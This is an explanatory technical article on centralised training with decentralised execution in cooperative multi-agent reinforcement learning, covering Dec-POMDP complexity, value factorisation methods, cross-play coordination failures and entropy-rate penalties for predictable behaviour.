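# Does centralised training with decentralised execution make multi-agent AI systems predictable?

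## Agents trained together that act on partial information

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is a method for building teams of artificial agents. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use what every agent sees and does, and often facts about the environment that no agent sees. At deployment, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations alone. CTDE is a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes it as by far the most popular approach in that field.

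One example is the simulated warehouse introduced in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) and still in use, where a team of robots fetches shelves on request, carries them to a workstation and puts them back. Each robot sees only the three-by-three square of cells around it. The smallest warehouse in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures 10 by 11 cells and the largest 16 by 29, so a robot sees about 8 per cent of the floor in the smallest and about 2 per cent in the largest. At each step it can stand still, move forward, turn left, turn right, or pick up or drop a shelf. The team earns one point per delivery and nothing for the many steps that lead up to it. An empty robot can pass beneath the shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the corridors, where it may meet another coming the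 other way. In the version used in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a collision ends the episode.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper whose results date from the early 2000s, set it out as a generalisation of older models with a single decision-maker. Its parts are these:

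- a set of agents, here the robots;
- a set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state. A state describes the whole warehouse: where each robot stands, which way it faces, what it carries, which shelves are on request;
- a set of actions for each agent. One action from every agent makes up a joint action;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
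- a reward function R(s, a), which gives one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function O that gives the probability of each combination of observations once the new state has come about;
- a horizon, meaning the number of steps before the task ends, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Because there is only one reward, the agents have no conflict of interest. What divides them is information.

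An agent's local history is the sequence of its own past observations and actions. Its policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every local history it could have. The set of all the agents' policies, one each, is the joint policy π. A joint policy has an expected return, which is the average total reward that the team would collect over many runs:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

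Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest J when each agent can act only on its local history. Amato notes that at least one optimal joint policy is always deterministic, so agents don't need to act at random to achieve the highest J. However, a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history.

### Why a partial view of the world is also a partial view of the team

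A single agent that cannot see the state can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its decision. Teammates cannot keep a joint belief this way because it would require everyone's observations, and *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) points out that agents have no access to these during execution. Each robot has seen a different part of the floor, so the robots hold different beliefs.

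Whether a loaded robot should enter a corridor can depend on whether another robot, out of view, is about to enter from the far end. Even a correct guess at the other robot's position would not settle the matter, since that robot acts on its own history, perhaps on a shelf that it passed a minute ago. The first robot therefore needs beliefs about the state, what its teammate has seen, and the rule by which the teammate turns what it has seen into movement. In *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023), the planning agent's belief covers combinations of an environment state, the other agents' histories and the other agents' policies. If the teammate reasons in the same way, its action also depends on its beliefs about the first robot, and *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) observes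 that the agents would then need beliefs about beliefs without end.

Training the robots together cuts this regress short. They do not have to work out one another's policies during a delivery, because the algorithm has already adjusted each policy to the others over many simulated runs. If all the robots learned to give way to whoever comes from the left, each acts as though it knew the others would follow the same rule. Each policy therefore has a built-in assumption that the robot's teammates are the ones it trained with.

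### How hard it is to find the best joint policy

Planning is harder when part of the state is hidden, and harder still when a second agent has its own partial view. The following results assume a finite horizon and a planner with a complete model of the task. When the agents can see the full state, finding the best policy is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time. For one agent with hidden state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the existing exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. For two or more agents with separate partial views, the problem is called a Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is complete for NEXP, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time, and therefore that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. They add that an exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself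 grows exponentially.

Their proof illustrates the source of the difficulty with a square floor and a set of rules about which types of tile may lie side by side. The environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its position, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. The team can avoid ever losing a point only if both agents' policies encode the same complete tiling, and the floor can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. Any valid tiling would work, as long as both agents use the same one. Such an arbitrary agreement is a convention, and a joint policy can contain thousands of them.

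Planning for a decentralised team is hard because the agents' choices have to be settled together. The number of possible policies shows the scale of the problem but can mislead about this cause. By Amato's formula, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 31 possible observation histories over five steps, which makes 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. A pair of such agents has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. A central controller that saw both agents' observations would have even more policies to choose from, since it could imitate every decentralised team and do other things too. Its problem is still easier, because it can choose the best action at one history without regard to what it would have done at histories that did not occur. In a decentralised team, an agent's local history is compatible with many different histories of its teammates. Its best action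 depends on what they would do in each of those, and their best actions depend in turn on what it would do.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is easier (NP-complete) if no agent affects another's movements or observations and their pooled observations reveal the full state. Warehouse robots meet neither condition, because they can block each other and much of the floor is out of every robot's view.

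For teams of any practical size, then, engineers deploy joint policies that nobody has shown to be optimal. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) discusses a weaker standard alongside full optimality, under which no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy. A joint policy that meets this standard is a Nash equilibrium, but it may still perform poorly. In the Climb Game, a small test case with two agents and three actions each, the best pair of actions earns 11, but if either agent alone departs from that pair, the team can lose 30. Agents that explore by trial and error tend to settle on a safer pair that earns less, where neither agent can improve the team's return by changing only its own action.

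*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures how much return learned teams give up, using maintenance problems small enough to compute a near-optimal centralised policy for comparison. Each of four agents looked after one component of a deteriorating system. When the system needed all four components to work, the decentralised algorithms fell short of the centralised benchmark by 0.3 per cent on average. When any one working component was enough, the average gap rose to 10.3 per cent, and the best algorithm still fell 6.3 per cent short. This pattern makes sense, because redundancy turns maintenance into a question of who should do the repair. Part of the gap may be unavoidable when agents act without the others' information, and part may come from the algorithms failing to find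 the best decentralised policy. Comparison with a centralised benchmark can't separate the two.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

The idea behind CTDE is older than the learning algorithms that now implement it. Amato traces it to the theory of team decisions that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in the 1950s and 1960s, where it was natural to derive a plan for the whole team and then give each member its part. Bernstein and colleagues kept that division when they described their subject as centralised planning for distributed agents, in which one planner has the whole model and several agents have local views. Reinforcement learning later replaced the planner with a training phase. The algorithm no longer needs an explicit model of the task, only a simulator in which it can observe all the agents at once.

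Amato writes that, to the best of his knowledge, CTDE "has never been formally defined", and he uses the term broadly, to include any information or coordination that agents have in learning but lack in execution. *ACPO* (2026), which presents a new training method, uses a narrower definition that requires policies to be decentralised during training as well. It puts methods that train one joint policy and then distil it, by training separate policies to imitate it, in a different category. Under the broad definition, CTDE describes who has what information and when. Algorithms that fit this description may have little else in common, so a guarantee proved for one need not hold for another.

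CTDE has two alternatives. In centralised training and execution, a single controller sees everything and directs every agent, during deployment as well as training. This can outperform a decentralised team, but it requires fast, reliable communication throughout, and the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. Five warehouse robots with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, while ten have almost ten million. In decentralised training and execution, each agent learns alone from the start. This is the only option when there is no simulator or other central training phase. Its main problem is that each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. CTDE avoids the need for communication at deployment and reduces the problem of a changing environment during training, which explains much of its appeal, although Amato cautions that it does not always perform best.

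Most CTDE algorithms belong to one of two families. In the family with a centralised critic, each agent has an actor, a network that turns its local history into a probability for each action. A critic, which receives the joint history and sometimes the true state, estimates the return the team can expect from its present situation. After a batch of simulated play, the algorithm compares the results with the critic's estimate. It then adjusts each actor to make actions more likely if they led to better results than estimated, and less likely if they led to worse ones. MAPPO, a widely used member of the family, also limits how much one update can change a policy. After training, the critic is no longer used, and only the actors go into the robots. Amato warns that a critic given only the true state can harm learning when the agents cannot see that state.

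Value factorisation has no separate actors. Each agent learns a score Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for every action given its local history, and during training the algorithm combines these scores into one estimate of the team's return. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the scores. QMIX passes them through a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so that a rise in any agent's score never lowers the team's estimate. This restriction is meant to ensure a property called Individual-Global-Max, which means that if each agent picks the action with its own highest score, the resulting joint action also has the highest team estimate. At deployment, the agents no longer need the mixing network, and each takes its own highest-scoring action. However, these methods cannot represent the rewards of some tasks. Suppose that two robots receive a reward of 1 if both go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise.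 VDN's team estimates for left-left and right-right would have to total 2, and those for left-right and right-left would have to total 0, but both totals are sums of the same four scores. QMIX cannot represent this reward exactly either. The agents may still learn to go left together, since an inaccurate estimate can still be highest for a correct joint action, but the form of the estimate does not ensure it.

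### Two changes at deployment

When a CTDE team leaves the simulator, it loses the critic or mixing network, the joint history and any view of the true state. The effect on the agents depends on the kind of algorithm. An actor that used only its local history throughout training still receives the same kind of input, but it loses a source of correction. A policy distilled from a joint policy must imitate decisions based on information the agent no longer has. Two situations that called for different actions in the joint policy may look identical to the agent.

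The partners may also change. An operator may add a robot from another manufacturer or retrain half of the fleet, or a person may step into the corridor. Some partners also keep adjusting their behaviour in response to what they meet. A change of partners and a loss of information can happen separately. A team can lose its critic but keep all its original members, and agents that learned in a fully decentralised way have no privileged information to lose but can still meet unfamiliar partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses CTDE to mean a setting in which agents play with the partners they trained with. It calls this "quite different" from zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate with an independently trained partner without prior contact or further learning.

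Two scores measure the difference. Let A and B be joint policies from separate training runs, each with a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. The self-play score of A is the expected return when A's player 1 meets A's player 2. The cross-play score is the expected return when A's player 1 meets B's player 2, averaged over all pairs of different runs. In a simple example from Hu and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on a lever and earn 1.0 every time. Agents that haven't trained together and can't tell the levers apart can do no better than pick at random, which earns 0.1 on average.

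They also tested the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. A perfect game scores 25. They trained twelve agents with one algorithm, SAD, varying the random seed and the network's architecture. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. The cards stayed hidden in both cases, as the rules require, so the fall reflects the change of partner alone. The agents' conventions had diverged. In one pairing, a player hinted at a colour to mean that the partner should discard its first card, but the partner took the hint to mean that it should play its second. The size of the drop varies a good deal with how the agents are trained. Another self-play agent that Hu and colleagues examined scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

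## What it would mean to guarantee predictable behaviour

Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents follow the same policy whoever their partner is. Partners from the same training run respond correctly to their hints, but partners from a different run often don't. Whether the agents' behaviour is predictable therefore depends on who is trying to predict it. A useful guarantee has to specify who that observer is, what the observer knows, which partners and environments the guarantee covers, and exactly what the observer can predict.

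### Four possible guarantees

An engineer who calls a team of warehouse robots predictable could mean any of these:

| Guarantee | Statement | Who relies on it | What they need to know | Partners and environments covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The expected return J(π) is at least b | The operator | The bound, from a proof or from many test runs | The joint policy π, in the environment of the proof or tests |
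| Forecast | A partner can name the agent's next action with a stated accuracy | A teammate or a person nearby | Their own observations, and whatever they know of the agent's policy | A stated group of partners |
| Low randomness | The agent's trajectories contain at most a stated amount of chance | An observer with a long record of this agent | The current state and the pattern of past behaviour | One fixed policy, while the environment and the other agents stay the same |
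| Safety | A forbidden outcome never occurs, or occurs with probability at most δ | Anyone whom the outcome would harm | Nothing at the time, since they don't have to predict anything | Every situation within the assumptions of the proof or test |

A reward guarantee does not rule out rare disasters, because J is an average. Suppose a normal run earns 20 points and a run with an early collision earns none. If one run in a thousand has an early collision, the average falls only from 20 to 19.98. Some training methods extend a reward bound to an uncertainty set, a stated range of environments or partner behaviours, but the bound is still on an average, so a system can meet it despite rare collisions unless the reward penalises them heavily.

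A safety guarantee needs a time span as well as a probability. A collision risk of 0.1 per cent per step, if independent from one step to the next, becomes a risk of about 39 per cent over 500 steps. Safety doesn't require predicting what a robot will do. A shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions, can stop a robot before it collides even if nobody knew which way it would turn.

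Scoring a forecast requires deciding what counts as correct. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studies agents that work together in a simulated home and replan at different times, so one is usually in the middle of an action when the other makes its forecast. An agent that sees its partner walking through the living room may predict "go to the table", which the partner is already doing, rather than the partner's next action, putting down a cup. The paper reports a lenient score that accepts either answer and a strict score that accepts only the next action, because the lenient score doesn't distinguish recognising the current action from anticipating the next one.

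### One policy, two observers

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an observer gives the possible actions probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose half the training runs produce robots that keep left when they pass each other, and the other half produce robots that keep right. A partner trained in the same run as a left-keeping robot has adapted to it, so the partner can give "left" a probability of 1, and its uncertainty is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A newcomer who knows both conventions, but not which run the robot came from, has to give each a probability of one half. Its uncertainty is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit, although the robot's policy is deterministic in both cases. With ten equally likely conventions, the newcomer's uncertainty would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

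*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) calls the entropy a newcomer faces "population entropy" and defines it as the entropy of the average of all the policies in a group. In the example above, the average policy goes left half of the time, so the population entropy is 1 bit even though each policy's own entropy is 0. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found a similar split among partners trained for a cooking game. When an agent holding an onion stands in the bottom left corner of a ring-shaped kitchen, facing up, some policies prefer to move up and circle clockwise, while others prefer to move right and circle anticlockwise.

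A newcomer can often learn a convention by watching. If there are only two possible conventions and the robot always follows the same one, a single encounter reduces the newcomer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0. But the newcomer enters that encounter without knowing which convention the robot follows. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) uses scripted partners that cycle through their actions in a regular pattern but start each episode at a random point. With four actions, a learning agent has a one in four chance of getting the first one right, according to the paper, because it has seen no earlier behaviour.

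Roboticists have separate words for what the two observers need. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), motion is predictable if someone who knows the task can anticipate it, and legible if someone who watches it can tell what the goal is. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm reaching for one of two adjacent targets. An observer who knows the target would expect the straight path, but anyone else may be unable to tell which target the arm is heading for. A path that curves away from the other target early reveals the goal sooner, but is longer and less expected. Joint training gives agents little reason to make a convention legible, because every partner they meet in training already follows it.

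An outside observer may know nothing about an agent's training and have only a record of what it did. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what such an observer can predict about the agent once the environment changes. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the original environment. They call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

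In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. It then meets patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Two models of the disease fit all the data from the original patients equally well, but one favours the first treatment for the new patients and the other favours the second. The second treatment's advantage in expected utility could be as low as −0.4 or as high as 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Under the theorem, a decision is easier to rule out if the new condition was already common in the original environment. Ruling out an unsafe decision amounts to a safety guarantee. The result concerns a single agent, but changing its partners also changes its environment, and a record of self-play contains no encounters with unfamiliar partners.

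### Reward without forecasts, and forecasts without reward

In Hu and colleagues' lever game, two players who trained together are certain to earn the maximum reward, but a newcomer can't predict which lever either will choose. A guarantee of high reward therefore doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour. A designer can even aim for high reward and concealment at the same time. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the planner has to secure its return while protecting confidential information from an observer who has a complete model of the task.

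Good forecasts do not imply a high reward either. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging point is easy to predict but delivers nothing. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) provides a less extreme case from logs of agents working on software and web tasks. In one set of software logs, uncertainty about the next step was 2.16 bits without any context, 1.06 bits given the previous step and 0.79 bits given the previous three. With three steps of context, failed runs were about as predictable as successful ones, with uncertainty differing by no more than 0.07 bits.

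### Entropy rate

A forecast guarantee concerns one action at a time. The entropy rate measures a whole trajectory, as the average uncertainty that each step adds over an unlimited run:

h̄(π) = lim (1/T) H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T), as T grows without limit

Here X_t is the state at step t when the agent follows policy π. If the next state depends only on the current one, the entropy rate equals the long-run average of a simpler quantity, the local entropy:

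l(x) = −Σ P_π(x, y) log P_π(x, y)

The sum runs over all states y, and P_π(x, y) is the probability that y follows x. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two cells has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step, while one that walks a fixed loop has a rate of 0.

Uncertainty about what an agent will do next is different from uncertainty about where it is now. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that moves back and forth between two states. An observer who sees the current state can almost always predict the next one, but without that knowledge, an observer at a random moment has about 1 bit of uncertainty about which state the agent is in.

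The distinction affects which policies are best. A deterministic policy can always minimise the entropy rate. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead covers keeping uncertainty about the current state low at every step, and there randomising can help. In one of its examples, two actions each lead to a burst of uncertainty, but at different times. Any deterministic strategy reaches a peak entropy of 1.61 in natural-log units, while choosing between the actions at random lowers the peak to 1.50.

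### Training an agent to have a low entropy rate

Jarne Ornia and colleagues' method, predictability-aware reinforcement learning (PARL), subtracts the entropy rate from the reward. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] − k · h̄(π)

A larger k makes the agent give up more reward for a lower entropy rate.

The local entropy is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on the policy, which changes throughout training. PARL replaces it with a surrogate that depends only on the state x and the action u:

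s(x, u) = −Σ P(x, u, y) log P(x, u, y)

P(x, u, y) is the probability that action u in state x leads to state y, so the surrogate measures uncertainty about an action's result but not about which action the agent will choose. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between two corridors and its wheels never slip, its local entropy is 1 bit but the surrogate is 0.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the average surrogate never exceeds the true entropy rate and equals it for every deterministic policy. They also prove that some deterministic policy minimises the surrogate, and that any deterministic policy that does so also minimises the true entropy rate. These results do not guarantee a minimal entropy rate for a policy that still randomises and has reached only a local minimum of the surrogate. They also assume one agent that sees the full state, so they do not directly cover a Dec-POMDP.

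In practice, the algorithm has to learn P, so it trains a network to predict the next state. It uses the logarithm of the squared prediction error to estimate the surrogate. The main version, PAPPO, adds the penalty to PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO is based on.

The penalty changed how agents behaved in two small grid worlds. In one, the robot earns 1 point for reaching a goal past moving obstacles, or 0.95 if it first switches them off. PPO agents tried to dodge the obstacles, while predictability-aware PPO (PAPPO) agents switched them off. In the other, part of the floor is slippery, and a robot that enters it has a 35 per cent chance of spinning in a random direction. PPO agents crossed the slippery area, while PAPPO agents went round it.

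The cost in reward is clearer in the simulated walking robots of MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each setting, the experimenters trained ten agents and ran each of them 50 times. These are the averages when the trained agents acted deterministically:

| Weight k | Walker: reward | Walker: entropy rate | Ant: reward | Ant: entropy rate | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
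| 0 (PPO) | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

The entropy rates can be negative because the states are continuous, so only the differences between them are informative. The estimate averages the logarithm of the squared prediction error, so the fall from 0.52 to −6.44 for Ant means that the typical squared error became about a thousand times smaller. At that setting, reward fell by 60 per cent for Ant and 61 per cent for Walker, but by only 14 per cent for HalfCheetah. The small gains at low k may be noise, as the standard deviation of the reward was above 1,000 in 14 of the 15 cases. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe their policies as near-optimal, which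 fits the low weights much better than the high ones.

As Ant's reward fell, its episodes also grew longer, from 808 steps to 986, and its movements stayed within a much smaller range, so it may have become more predictable partly by doing less.

An agent with a deterministic policy can still score high on this measure. In a separate comparison, HalfCheetah agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm that produces deterministic policies, had an estimated entropy rate of 3.84. A version of PARL built on a different algorithm scored −0.02 and earned slightly more reward. The DDPG agents' choices added no randomness, so their high score must reflect how hard their movements were for the learned model to predict.

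In the driving experiments, which involve other vehicles, the effect of the penalty depended on the road. On a simulated highway, PAPPO agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. With a penalty weight of k = 1, their average reward rose from PPO's 18.88 to 20.89, because their episodes lasted longer, and their entropy rate fell from −0.88 to −1.51. At a roundabout, the same weight lowered the entropy rate from −0.23 to −2.21 and the reward from 29.26 to 16.83. The agents crossed at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty and they left it sooner that way. A lower entropy rate therefore does not guarantee safety.

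Some tasks reward regular behaviour. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, penalise the entropy of an agent's sequence of actions, given the sequence of states. Their method had a higher average score than the same algorithm without the penalty on all six walking and balancing tasks they tried. For a walking humanoid, the scores were 479 with the penalty and 317 without it. They caution that the penalty can do harm in tasks that require unpredictability, such as poker.

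Neither penalty ensures that outsiders know a fleet's convention. A fleet that keeps left and one that keeps right can both have an entropy rate of 0, in which case PARL penalises them equally and favours neither convention. Two manufacturers could each use PARL and produce fleets that run with complete regularity on their own but block each other when they share a floor. The penalty could favour a common convention if one option made the environment less random, like the path around the slippery floor, but both training runs would still have to find it.

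## The view that joint training already gives guarantees

Supporters of CTDE have a strong case when a team trains together and stays together. Many warehouses, for example, will only ever run one fleet, so robots that trained together need never meet another fleet's conventions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *QTRAN* that agents learning independently have no guarantee of converging, even with unlimited exploration. Joint training addresses this problem because the algorithm can evaluate the agents' actions together. If the resulting policies need only local histories, the operator can deploy the same team that scored well in simulation.

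Theorems support several steps of this argument. Some concern whether agents acting separately can carry out the team's best plan, and others concern whether training keeps improving that plan and where it stops. Predictable behaviour is a further inference, and whether that inference holds depends on the theorems' assumptions.

### When separate choices make up the best joint choice

The individual-global-max condition (IGM), which QMIX's non-negative weights are meant to ensure, has an exact definition due to Son and colleagues. Let h be the joint history, a a joint action, and Q(h, a) the return that the team can expect after taking a. The agents' individual scores satisfy IGM at h if

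argmax Q(h, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

where argmax means the action with the highest score. When the condition holds, the agents' own best actions form the best joint action, and training becomes cheaper too. To find the best joint action for ten robots with five actions each, the algorithm compares 50 individual scores instead of almost ten million joint actions.

Some tasks cannot satisfy IGM. Suppose only robot 1 can see whether the requested shelf is on the left or the right, and robot 2 has to fetch it. Robot 2's best action depends on what robot 1 saw, but robot 2's scores can't depend on it because robot 2's own history is the same in both cases. Son and colleagues call a task factorisable if suitable individual scores exist for every joint history, and their method covers only factorisable tasks.

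Even in a factorisable task, a learning method may be unable to find the right scores. Son and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C once and receive a shared payoff:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A), and the agents would choose it if each scored A highest. VDN, which adds the agents' scores, learns to score A lowest. In the experiment, the agents explored at random for 20,000 steps, so each agent tried each action against each of its partner's actions about equally often. The average payoff of A is then (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C each average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. Both agents therefore avoid A, and the team earns 0 instead of 8.

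The additive estimate that best fits all nine payoffs adds the two actions' average payoffs and subtracts the overall average of −4.44. This gives (A, A) an estimate of −6.22, the lowest of the nine, although its actual payoff is the highest.

QMIX also earned 0. If it scores A above B for one agent, its team estimate for A must be at least as high as for B whatever the partner does. In the game, A is better than B only when the partner also plays A. QMIX ended up estimating about −8 for all five pairs that contain A, which is their average payoff, and about 0 for the other four. An estimate that follows the same rule could still have put A first. Estimating 8 for (A, A) and −6 for every other pair gives a total squared error of 288, against 320 for the solution QMIX found. So the restriction made the best action hard to find but didn't rule it out. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020)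 also describes QMIX's failure in a harder version of the game as a local optimum.

The same thing happened in a longer task. Son and colleagues trained predators that earned 1 point if two or more caught a prey together and lost points if one caught it alone. With four predators and larger penalties, VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey.

### Two repairs

QTRAN learns two estimates of the team's return. One is unrestricted and the other is the sum of the agents' scores. In a fully observed game, the sum must equal the unrestricted estimate at the joint action the agents would choose and be no lower than it elsewhere. Under partial observation, a further term corrects for what the agents cannot see. In the three-action game, the learned sum was 8.00 for (A, A) and 6.13 for (A, B), whose true payoff is −12. This large overestimate did no harm because 6.13 is still below 8,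 and both agents chose A.

QTRAN encourages this relationship through penalties in its training objective, so a trained network may violate it. QPLEX instead builds IGM into the network. It calculates each action's shortfall dᵢ, which is the agent's highest score minus the score of that action, and estimates the team's return as

Q(h, a) = V(h) − Σ λᵢ(h, a) · dᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

V is the value of the best joint action, and the weights λᵢ must be positive but can differ for each joint action. In the game, V is 8, and each agent's shortfall can be set to 0 for A and 1 for B and C. A weight of 20 on agent 2 then gives (A, B) an estimate of 8 − 20 = −12, and a weight of 4 on each agent gives (B, B) an estimate of 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. The formula can match every payoff, and because no shortfall is negative, no joint action can score higher than the one combining the agents' own best actions.

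Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every team estimate that satisfies IGM, given networks able to approximate any function. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) points out that QTRAN's proofs don't establish the same result for QTRAN. He also notes that implementations of QPLEX often calculate the weights from the true state without the joint history. Under partial observation, these implementations cannot represent every estimate that satisfies IGM.

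A method that can represent the right answer may still fail to learn it. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 17 combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. QPLEX had the highest average win rate, but QTRAN, which had solved the matrix games, did worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that QTRAN's loose enforcement of IGM hurt it because the agents collected their training data by following their individual scores. In the matrix games, the data had covered all nine pairs evenly, so this problem could not arise.

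### Updating one agent at a time

Methods with a centralised critic adjust the policies directly, and adjustments that would each help on their own can hurt the team when made together. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents who each choose a number and receive the product as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve and learns where to put the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, for an expected reward of −0.0625. The paper's limit on policy changes lets each mean move by up to 1 in one update. Agent 1 does best to raise its mean to 0.75, because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 does best to lower its mean to −0.75, because agent 1's is negative. Either move alone would raise the expected reward to 0.1875, but the two together lower it to −0.5625.

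Kuba and colleagues therefore update the agents in turn. After agent 1 has moved to 0.75, the best update for agent 2 is an increase to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.9375.

This works in general because of a formula for the advantage of a joint action, meaning how much better it is than the current policy's average. For agents in any order,

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

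Each term on the right is what one agent's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it. If each agent in turn finds an action that makes its term positive, the joint action is an improvement. The formula holds in any cooperative game of this kind, so the method doesn't require the team's value to take the special forms that VDN and QMIX use.

The corresponding result for policies is a lower bound on the return of the new joint policy π′:

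J(π′) ≥ J(π) + Σ [ Lᵢ − C · D(πᵢ, πᵢ′) ]

Lᵢ is the estimated gain from agent i's change, based on the old policy's data and given the changes earlier agents have already made. D measures how much the agent's action probabilities changed in the state where they changed most. The constant C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. An agent can make its bracket 0 by keeping its old policy, so the bracket's maximum is at least 0. If every agent in turn maximises its bracket, the return therefore never falls from one update to the next, a property called monotonic improvement.

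The constant C is too large for the exact method to be practical. With γ = 0.99, it is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the bound would justify only tiny updates. Kuba and colleagues' two practical algorithms use approximations. HATRPO limits the size of each update, and HAPPO clips it as PPO does. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later justified both more directly by showing that they are instances of a general scheme with its own guarantees. It concludes that HATRPO improves monotonically and converges to a set of Nash equilibria.

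Both algorithms also allow each agent its own policy, which can greatly improve the team's results. In another of Kuba and colleagues' examples, an even number of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Agents with separate policies can succeed every time. If they must all use one identical policy and can't tell which half they belong to, the best they can do is each choose at random with equal odds, and a team of ten then succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. Giving each agent its own number as an extra input lets a shared policy choose different actions for different agents.

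The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state, so it does not cover a warehouse robot that sees only nine cells. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that each policy gives every action some minimum probability in every state. A robot with such a policy always has some chance of driving into a shelf, if that is one of its actions.

### Why improvement can stop early

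As in the Climb Game, training can settle on a Nash equilibrium with a lower reward than the best joint policy. *ACPO* shows how this happens in a game where matching on A, B or C gives a reward of 5, 10 or 20 respectively, and any mismatch gives a penalty of 20. All three matches are Nash equilibria, because if only one agent changes its action, the result is a mismatch.

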